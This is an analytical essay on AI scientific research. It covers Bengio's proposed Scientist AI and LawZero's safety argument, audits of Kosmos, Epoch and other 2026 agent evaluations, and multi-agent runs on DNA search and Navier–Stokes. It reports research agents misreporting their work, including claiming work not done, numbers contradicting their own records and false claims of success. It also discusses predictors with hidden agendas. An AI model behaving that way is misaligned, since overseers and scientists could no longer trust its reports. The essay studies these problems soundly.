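Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to affect the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that a machine needs all three to pose the danger they fear. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities, and its training would give it no preference about what happens in the world.

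The system would train on a fixed set of data, so it could improve its score only by changing its own internal numbers, not anything outside the computer. Otherwise, a predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. The cancer system, for example, could recommend experiments with obvious results, since its forecasts for those would nearly always be right.

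The system would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder for it to pursue a plan. Each question would have just one correct probability, so a hidden goal could not influence the choice between equally good answers. Contradictory questions are an exception because they have no single correct probability. If someone asks how a patient would respond to a drug that both is and isn't in her blood, the calculation divides zero by zero and any answer fits. The system should refuse to answer such questions.

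A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If the system reports that a drug is promising, investors may fund the trials that the drug needs to succeed. People could avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that forecast would be less useful to an investor, who wants to know what will happen once people have seen it.

The hardest case is a theory that explains the data but also contains a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to discourage this, because the extra instructions would make a theory longer. However, a theory of published cancer research already has to describe people with goals, including researchers who want grants and companies that want sales, so a hidden agenda may add little to its length. Bengio and colleagues agree that this threat needs more research.

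### LawZero and the safety argument of 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its initial funding was $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio was convinced by January 2026 that developers could build AI without hidden goals, a problem he had despaired of three years earlier.

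LawZero published its main argument for this approach that summer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. They require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning developers never reward or select a predictor for the effects of using it. The predictor can still forecast those effects. For example, it might estimate how many patients would die in a trial, but training would give it no reason to change the estimate to start or stop the trial.

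They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, we group possible predictors by how well they score in training, before training has favoured any of them, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 100%, which is uninformative.

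The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. To help bring about a disaster, a cancer system might have to underestimate the danger of dozens of related experiments while giving sensible answers to everything else. Very few possible predictors would happen to do that. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing the disaster. Both arguments are reasonable, but the result depends on how small R and C are. The paper gives requirements for turning ordinary documents into suitable training data but no finished method, so it does not yet describe a complete system in which anyone could measure R and C.

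The limit also does not cover some important dangers, such as honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest predictor, or agents that use the predictor as a component. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says that separate, auditable code would handle actions such as searching or using tools. A safety check would withhold any answer rated too risky.

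Consequence-invariance could be difficult to maintain in a successful product. Suppose a company trains five versions of the cancer system and finds after a year that one has led to twice as many discoveries as the others. The company would naturally keep that version and discard the rest. But that would select a predictor for its effects on the world, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid. They would allow the company to add the year's experimental results to the data for a new training run, but not to choose a version by how many discoveries it led to. For the safety argument to hold, the company would have to disregard some obvious evidence of usefulness.

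### Would tools become agents anyway?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will tend to replace tools for two reasons. People will prefer a machine that does a job to one that only gives advice. Agents will also give better answers, because a system that can choose what to observe and compute will learn more than one that can only use what it is given.

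A cancer system has many choices of this kind to make, such as which papers to reread, which calculations deserve more time, which database to search and which experiment to run. The methods that teach a machine to choose good actions can also teach it to make these choices well. A tool will probably give worse answers if it makes none of these choices, but making all of them would turn it into something close to an agent.

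The argument is strong, but some of these choices are much safer than others. Rereading a paper affects little outside the computer, while ordering a new virus might affect many people. Tool AI lets a machine direct its own thinking as long as people control what it does in the world. But a machine trained by reward to manage its own research might also learn to pursue goals outside that research. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by putting choices about searching and tool use in separate code that people can inspect.

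Waiting for human approval slows a tool down less, proportionally, when the work itself is slow. If an experiment on living cells takes two weeks and a person takes one day to approve it, approval adds about 7% to the time. If the experiment is a computer simulation that takes a second, approving every run would make the research almost impossible. Agents therefore have a much bigger advantage in software than in cancer biology, at least until automated laboratories become very fast. People could approve simulations in large batches, but then they would no longer be checking each choice.

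Turning a tool into an agent is easy. Someone could ask the cancer system for the next experiment, have a robot run it, give the system the result and ask again. Even if every answer is honest and the system remembers nothing, the loop as a whole pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want safety checks and laws to limit it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that much ordinary software already acts without human approval, from factory robots to share-trading programs. Infobae reports that Bengio accepts that most leading AI companies still prefer autonomous agents, partly for the prospect of quick profits.

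A more philosophical objection is that thinking requires a goal. Karnofsky quoted an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to pick the right answer out of a vast number of possible ones. Alignment Forum's *oracle ai* summarises a similar argument, that a process which selects correct beliefs has the goal of selecting correct beliefs. That may be a fair use of the word "goal", but a system can have a goal about its beliefs without having one about the world. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order has to find one arrangement among trillions, but that doesn't mean it would resist someone adding a name.

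### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost every problem of both kinds. In a 2008 paper that Karnofsky criticised, Steve Omohundro had gone further and defined any artificial intelligence as a system with goals that "it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so a tool would not count as an AI at all.

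The definitions from Good and Bostrom require only intellectual performance. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish intelligence from the drive to use it. Bengio has described machines with no self and no goals, which would be "just pure knowledge machines", and his account does not rule out such a machine knowing far more than people do.

These definitions are closer than they look, because a system can be good at choosing actions without carrying them out. A chess program that prints its moves for a person to play is as good at chess as one with a robot arm. The cancer system also chooses between actions when it compares experiments and finds the one that leads to the most knowledge. If "steering" means the ability to choose effective actions, an adviser can have it. Requiring the adviser to carry them out as well would imply that Stephen Hawking was less intelligent because he could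 barely move.

Still, naming one good experiment takes much less steering than running a research programme. A programme lasts for years, and its leaders have to respond when a sample spoils, a rival publishes first or the money runs out. An adviser could handle these problems if people reported each one and followed its advice, and we could compare the results with those of the best human-led programmes. A system that could only list experiments, and could not work out what to do when they failed, would be good at prediction but poor at steering. Yudkowsky and Soares would have good reason not to call it superintelligent, even if its knowledge of cancer exceeded any person's.

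The cancer system fails most definitions because it knows only about cancer. It would be a narrow superhuman system, like AlphaFold. If it were equally good at everything else, lacking a laboratory would not disqualify it under Bostrom's definition. Google DeepMind's standard is harder to apply, because the tens of thousands of experts the system would be compared with can run their own experiments. A fair comparison would give the system laboratory staff who did exactly what it advised, so that the result measured its judgement rather than its inability to run experiments itself.

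## Kosmos, a system that reads papers and analyses datasets

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a research question and a dataset, works on them for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on its findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Kosmos* in November 2025, along with seven results they call discoveries. Many of these researchers work for Edison Scientific, the San Francisco company that makes the system. Kosmos is a useful test case because it already exists and scientists have checked many of its conclusions one by one.

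### From a dataset to a report

A scientist starts Kosmos with a dataset and a broad objective, such as explaining why cooling protects the brain. Kosmos then works in cycles, assigning up to ten tasks in each cycle to AI agents that work in parallel. Some agents write and run code to analyse the data, while others find and read scientific papers. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to what its makers call a world model, and uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks.

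This world model is a shared record of what the agents have found so far, unlike the world model in Bengio's Scientist AI, which generates theories. Kosmos uses the record because AI agents tend to lose track of their work after a certain number of steps. With it, no single agent has to keep track of the whole project.

An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, which together involve 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Every statement cites either a paper or the notebook of code behind it, so readers can trace each claim to its source, but they still need to check it. One report described a very strong correlation, but a scientist who redid the analysis found a weak one that could easily have been chance. An agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

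### Why cooling protects a mouse's brain

One of the seven runs used data from Aizad Kamal and colleagues, who had found that switching on certain neurons in mice cools the animals and protects their brains from injury. They switched on these neurons in eleven mice, let six of them cool and kept five warm, then compared both groups with six control mice. Only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than the controls, so the protection depended on the cooling. The researchers then measured the small molecules in the animals' brains.

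Kosmos analysed these measurements to find which chemical changes might explain the protection. It first rescaled the data, because some molecules were far more abundant than others, then looked for the molecules that differed most between the groups. The most affected family was the nucleotides, which make up DNA and RNA and also carry energy in cells.

Kosmos then found that levels of the ingredients of nucleotides had mostly fallen while those of several finished nucleotides had risen. A cell can make nucleotides from scratch, which takes a lot of energy, or recycle parts of old ones, which biologists call salvage. The pattern suggested salvage. A literature agent found earlier research in which salvage saved energy in cells that were cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos also tested whether the brain had instead been making more nucleotides from scratch. If it had, nucleotide levels should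 have risen and fallen with those of the ingredients. Kosmos found no strong relationship of this kind and ruled this explanation out.

Kamal and colleagues had reached the same main conclusion in work they had not yet published. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 molecules were also in their top 15, and the estimated sizes of the changes were almost identical (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). Both analyses did much the same calculation on the same measurements, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. The agreement about salvage is better evidence, because the objective did not mention salvage.

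Kosmos was too confident in ruling out the alternative. The data recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, which doesn't reveal how fast the brain was making it, just as the depth of a bath doesn't tell us how fast the taps are running. Mitchener and colleagues accept this. With only 17 mice, the analysis could also easily have missed a real relationship.

The salvage explanation was not obvious beforehand, and it would have been new to almost everyone except the people who ran the experiment. If Kosmos had analysed the data first and later experiments had confirmed the explanation, it could reasonably be called an insight. But people had already done most of the work behind it. They found the neurons, thought of keeping one group warm, and told Kosmos that the protection depended on cooling.

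Three of the seven results reproduce human findings in this way. Mitchener and colleagues count the other four as new contributions. The most ambitious concerns a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Kosmos found that as mice age, neurons there reduce the activity of genes for flippases, proteins that keep a certain fatty molecule on the inner side of the cell's membrane. On the outer side, this molecule is an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells, which were increasing the activity of genes for detecting and eating cells that display such signals. The researchers who had collected the data had missed this pattern, but they then found it in a second mouse dataset and found a similar one in human brains. All of this evidence is about gene activity, so it is still a hypothesis that the neurons display the signal and that immune cells eat them as a result.

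People also helped Kosmos. In another Alzheimer's run, the scientists preferred the report from cycle 8 to the one from cycle 35, and wrote new titles and summaries for its discoveries before Kosmos produced the final version.

### How often Kosmos is right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without looking at Kosmos's code or sources. The paper gives percentages for each type of statement, and the counts in the table are the whole numbers that match those percentages.

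| Type of statement | How the scientists checked it | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | repeated the analysis with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | judged whether it followed reasonably from its context | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| **All** | | **79.4% (81 of 102)** |

A synthesis statement interprets the results. For example, data analysis showed that levels of certain nucleotides rose in cooled mice, and the synthesis was that the brain was recycling them to save energy. Any insight in a Kosmos report will usually be in the synthesis, so the figure for synthesis statements, the lowest in the table, matters most here.

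It was also the easiest test of the three. The scientists had to assume the context was correct and decide only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it. According to one statement that passed, a difference between the warm and cooled mice must be due to temperature, because both groups had their neurons switched on. This is correct, but it is simply why the experiment had a warm group.

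One statement that failed was about fats in cell membranes. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of fats in the cooled mice, 30.0% in the warm ones and 30.6% in the controls. Kosmos concluded that the brain was changing its membranes in a way that could help them work in the cold. The evaluator thought the difference might be too small to matter, and noted that the control group fell between the other two. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos makes such mistakes because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

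In a real report the context can be wrong too. Suppose a conclusion depends on one data analysis and one claim from the literature, and that mistakes in each are independent. The chance that all three are sound is then:

0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.41

The true figure could be quite different, because mistakes may cluster and a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad. The 57.9% is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 statements. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%.

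This test shows that Kosmos often draws reasonable conclusions, but it is only weak evidence of insight, because nobody had to judge whether the synthesis statements were new or important. Scientists from the collaborating groups rated novelty separately and mostly found it moderate to complete, but they rated only findings they had already picked out as valuable.

A Kosmos run produces three or four main findings with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 in total. If 79.4% are accurate, about 15 to 21 are wrong, and the report doesn't mark which. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to check whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, so an expert still has to go through them to find the valuable ones.

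Kosmos can still be useful. Human scientists also have many ideas that turn out to be wrong, and finding a good lead may be worth spending an afternoon ruling out a false one. The test had no human comparison, so we don't know how many interpretations in an ordinary scientific paper would hold up if checked the same way.

### Six months of research in 12 hours

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one Kosmos run does the work of several months of human research. Their first estimate assumes that an expert needs two hours for each data analysis and 15 minutes to read each paper:

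166 × 2 hours + 1,500 × 0.25 hours = 332 + 375 = 707 hours

At 174 working hours a month, this comes to about 4.1 months.

The estimate is based on how many analyses Kosmos ran and how many papers it read, so it would be the same if every conclusion were false. Another 166 pointless analyses would add 332 hours, or nearly two months, without improving the reports. An expert would also skip most of the reading, and might answer the same question with 30 analyses and 100 papers. At the same rates, that would take 85 hours, or about half a month.

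The second estimate is better because it starts from the findings. Seven collaborating research groups read Kosmos reports and estimated how long their laboratories would have needed to produce similar findings from the finished dataset without AI tools. The average was 6.14 months. This includes the time people spend thinking of ideas and abandoning bad ones, which may be why it is higher than the first estimate of 4.1 months.

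It also has obvious weaknesses. The groups were collaborators, and many of their members co-wrote the paper. They made their estimates after reading the answers, and it is hard to guess how long a discovery would have taken once we know what it is. They were not asked to leave out wrong findings. Their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

The groups also made estimates for earlier stages of the runs. The estimated research time roughly doubled from cycle 5 to cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. The later cycles were therefore still useful, but apparently less so per cycle than the first five.

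### Three hypotheses about radiation

The best outside check on Kosmos is *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), which audited three hypotheses Kosmos produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. It tested whether the genes Kosmos chose did better than genes chosen at random. This is a sensible test because the activity of thousands of genes rises and falls together, so almost any set of them may seem to predict something.

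| Kosmos's hypothesis | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond differently to radiation through the p53 gene | correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | false |
| Activity of the gene OGT before radiation predicts how strongly radiation switches down a certain group of genes in breast cancer cells | correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | not supported |
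| Activity of the gene CDO1 before radiation predicts how strongly radiation switches up another group of genes in the same cells | correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | supported |
| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | ranks 61% of pairs of patients correctly | 1.7% | uncertain |

OGT and CDO1 were two halves of one hypothesis, so Nusrat and Nusrat count one supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one.

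"False" is a little too strong for the p53 result. Four cell lines are too few to show much, since even a perfect match between the two rankings, or an exact reversal, would turn up by chance one time in twelve. The data neither support the hypothesis nor refute it. Kosmos's mistake was to present the result as an interesting discovery.

The CDO1 result is the most impressive, though "supported" may be generous. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well, but people have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so about 78 of them would. If Kosmos had searched them all for strong correlations, it would surely have found some candidates as good as CDO1. It may not have worked that way, since it also drew on research about metabolism and stress. Nusrat and Nusrat's test can't settle this because it used the same data as Kosmos, but a test on a new set of cell lines could.

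The 12-gene result is uncertain because the genes did well on one measure but not on another. They ranked patients by how soon their cancer returned better than about 98% of random gene sets did, but 37% of random sets had an estimated effect on risk at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing, and Kosmos may have rediscovered that in a new form.

The audit covered three hypotheses in one field, far too few to give an accuracy rate. It is more useful as an example of what checking such hypotheses involves. The statisticians used simple tools and public datasets, but someone had to realise that random genes were the right comparison, and Kosmos had not made that comparison convincingly.

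### Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI system can reach a correct result and explain it wrongly, as Kosmos did with SOD2, a protein that may protect the heart from scarring. Human analysts and Kosmos both identified it from genetic data as the strongest candidate, and their lists of 32 significant proteins had 31 in common. Kosmos then proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches, but current databases predict no such site there.

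Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this kind of mistake in a physics simulation, using agents that ran on general-purpose models rather than Kosmos. The agents had to find out whether the timing of light reaching a detector in ice could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good method measures the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first flash. At 10 metres, this was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

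Three of the five agents that got no hints used a different measure, the share of light that arrives in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres it also separated the particles well, with 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, but by 25 metres both were at 51%. Electrons scored higher at 10 metres because they produce much more light, so a few stray late flashes stretch out the event and make its first quarter last longer. The agents instead explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a sharper initial burst, although their own data showed the opposite.

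Anyone who believed the agents' explanation would have expected the method to keep working. So a wrong explanation matters even when the result is right, especially for a system meant to produce insights.

Eulig found errors of this type in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two other models. When he gave five agents the right measure, all of them used it correctly. When he gave five others a false hint about the physics, all of them rejected it because it contradicted their data, but one then defended another claim that its data also contradicted. There were few runs, and stronger models have since appeared. Still, the results fit the pattern seen with Kosmos, which is also better at carrying out an analysis than at interpreting it.

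Testing a claim under new conditions, such as a greater distance, exposed some of these errors. To catch the rest, Eulig recalculated the results with the correct measure, which is possible only when someone already knows what that measure is.

### AI researchers in late 2026

Kosmos is a year old, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since. They have not clearly overcome its weakness in judgement.

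Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, planning research and designing charts. It holds the models to the same standards as employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined tasks than at those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

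A person could make the same mistake, but a good researcher would look into a surprising number before announcing it. GPT-6 Astra had found a real pattern in the data and misinterpreted it, as Kosmos did with the membrane fats.

Epoch's November test of newer models, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they would be unreliable at checking themselves.

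A report that meets 82% of the requirements may need ten minutes of editing or a fresh start, depending on what is missing, so these scores don't mean that the models could take over 65% or 82% of the job. Epoch had already dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

Inventing something new seems to be harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the improvement from the paper's technique. The test covered only one technique, so the percentage might be very different for another.

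AI agents are improving quickly at more routine research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. At this pace, some of the weaknesses that Epoch found may soon disappear.

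Honest reporting is a separate problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, with requirements set by scientists. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement for its problem, though even the weakest agents met about 44% of the individual requirements. The integrity results are more worrying, since only 21 papers passed every check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4, while the other six agents had none. In most of the 114 failures, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the agent claimed to have done work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

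A second AI could check the first, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that AI reviewers give inflated marks to papers written by AI and penalise statements that are critical or point out risks. Stricter software can help. In one experiment the survey describes, an agent claimed success on all eight tasks when none had verifiably succeeded. The gap between claimed and verified success closed once the software required evidence before accepting a claim.

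Teams of agents have done much better in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof line by line. No comparable program can check whether a change in membrane fats has a meaningful effect on a mouse.

### Four questions for Kosmos

Nobody has shown that Kosmos outperforms any particular group of people. In the brain-cooling run, it matched the original team's analysis. In at least the solar-cell and ageing-brain runs, it noticed things that the people who collected the data had missed. For example, it found that solar cells produce less current when there is more solvent vapour in the air during manufacture, which the researchers later confirmed. But nobody gave the same data to a second human team, which might have done as well.

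Kosmos has worked on subjects as varied as brain chemistry, solar cells, genetics and the wiring of nervous systems, but its range of work is narrow, since it only reads, calculates and writes reports. The 2025 version could handle datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes and did poorly with raw data such as images. Edison Scientific has since published BixBench3, a set of 20 biology tasks that start from raw data, with datasets of 7 to 241 gigabytes, all too large for that version of Kosmos.

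Kosmos's biggest advantage is its superhuman speed, but the quality of its conclusions is not superhuman. By the first labour estimate, it did 707 hours of work in 12, about 59 times as fast as one expert. Google DeepMind's standard compares a superintelligence with perhaps 20,000 experts working for ten years. At 4.1 months of expert work per run and two runs a day, about 800 copies of Kosmos could match those experts' total hours in a year. Yet nobody would expect the copies to make as many discoveries as a whole scientific field makes in a decade. They would duplicate much of their work, about two-fifths of their interpretations might not follow from the evidence, and they could not run any experiments.

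Kosmos acts only inside the computer. It chooses which analyses to run and which papers to read, so it is an agent in a limited sense, but a person has to supply both the question and the data. The 2025 version could not download a public dataset to check its results against. Its conclusion that SOD2 protects the heart came from existing genetic data, and the scientists who worked with Kosmos have started laboratory experiments to test that conclusion.

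## Thousands of agents on one problem, and whether a group can be superintelligent

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced discoveries by large groups of agents. Anthropic used about 950 to search DNA databases, and OpenAI used about 10,000 to settle a famous question about fluids. Kosmos, by comparison, runs at most ten tasks at a time. Groups of hundreds or thousands of agents might have what Bostrom called collective superintelligence, in which no single member has to be superhuman.

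### A search through DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents early results from a biology group that the company formed that spring. The group uses Claude to search DNA for unfamiliar molecular machines. Biologists have found some of their best tools this way. They first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd run of repeats in the DNA of certain bacteria.

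Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks. Over 21.5 hours without anyone intervening, the agents ran 949 sessions, not necessarily all at once, and used about 216 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models read and write).

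The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent the scientists 19 reports. The important report began when one agent made a detour to read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing the report.

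Anthropic calls the new system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of a reverse transcriptase enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), biologists already knew of the enzyme, so Claude's contribution was noticing what surrounded it.

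Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests they have a function. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on these RNAs. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

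Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years and had identified the array and the partner protein more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had not published this but had shared key findings with Claude, which it had used regularly for three years. Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

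If Mestre's findings did reach the model, the agent may have spotted the pattern because it had in effect seen it before. Either way, specialists had also found it, so the agents' discovery of it in a day is better evidence of speed than of superhuman insight. By Anthropic's own estimate, an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis.

### The Navier–Stokes run

For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations could "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Many experts had expected viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, to prevent this because it tends to smooth out motion.

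OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for any amount of viscosity, a smooth outside force can set a still fluid moving so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinks and stretches like spaghetti as it speeds up. The result is about the Navier–Stokes equations rather than real fluids, which consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

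OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in unusual detail. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. They set groups of agents to work on all the problems still open, using a new internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.

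The researchers also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents over from the others, gave them the Euler solution, and later switched them to a better version of the model. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help.

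The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and written about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 600 times as many tokens as in the DNA search, if the companies count tokens the same way. The effort cost several million dollars, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

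The agents did the mathematics, but people acted much like a research director. They chose the problem, recognised a promising sign, moved resources and decided when groups should share ideas. The agents in the DNA search were more independent in this respect because they opened their own tasks, although people had to do the experiments.

GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it. This makes a hidden mistake in the reasoning extremely unlikely. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

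### What the agents started with

The main idea behind the proof came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one flow that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force, but the combined force may be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. By 2023 they had made the method work for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Most others in the field were using computer simulations. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock" at OpenAI's result.

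The rumours that prompted OpenAI's run concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to extend the Spanish method to the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster announced this result 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own, and his announcement appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first on that version of the Euler problem, but maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

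The dispute affects how we judge the agents' abilities, because choosing a method was a large part of the difficulty. A hint that the layered method could work with a smooth force would have spared them from trying many approaches that fail. Even without a leak, the agents could read the published papers, and OpenAI knew from the rumour that a breakthrough might be within reach. The run is strong evidence that AI can finish a very hard proof, but weaker evidence that it would have found the method by itself.

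Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also describes a practical problem of trust, because scientists need to know whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If they stop using the tools this way, it will at least be easier to tell what a model found independently.

### What a group adds

The simplest advantage of a group is that it can make many attempts at once. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt works, assuming that the attempts are independent and that a checker recognises any success.

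| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| zero | 0% | 0% |

A large group can therefore make success likely on a problem that each member has only a small chance of solving, but it can't do much about a problem that is far beyond every member.

Sharing partial results changes this. Suppose a proof needs three separate ideas and each agent has a 1% chance of finding each one. A given agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three, so 10,000 agents working separately have about a 1% chance of producing the proof. But about 100 of them will find each idea, and if they can recognise and pool the good ideas, the group will almost certainly succeed. Pooling each group's insights through Codex had the same purpose, though nobody knows how much it contributed.

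AI groups can also grow and share knowledge in ways that human groups cannot. *From AGI to ASI* points out that developers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, whereas every new member of a laboratory needs years of training. Copies of one model can combine what they have learned by averaging the changes training makes to their internal numbers.

Faster communication might make large organisations simpler too. Companies need layers of managers because a human chief executive can't talk to 10,000 employees every day, but an AI chief executive perhaps could. The Navier–Stokes agents still needed some structure, though. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, and these agents sent 2.7 million messages in total. If each message went to a single recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs ever communicated directly.

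*From AGI to ASI* describes several forms such a group might take, such as an automated company with beliefs and goals that belong to the company rather than to any member, or a market where specialised agents buy and sell services and prices direct them to the most valuable work. It suggests that a group like this could become superintelligent without anyone having designed it to. Research on how performance grows with the number of agents has only just begun, and the gains from adding agents depend largely on how easily a task can be divided.

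### What a group may lack

The calculations above assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not, because the copies have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If 10,000 copies all try the same approach, the group uses 10,000 times the computing power of one copy to make what is effectively one attempt.

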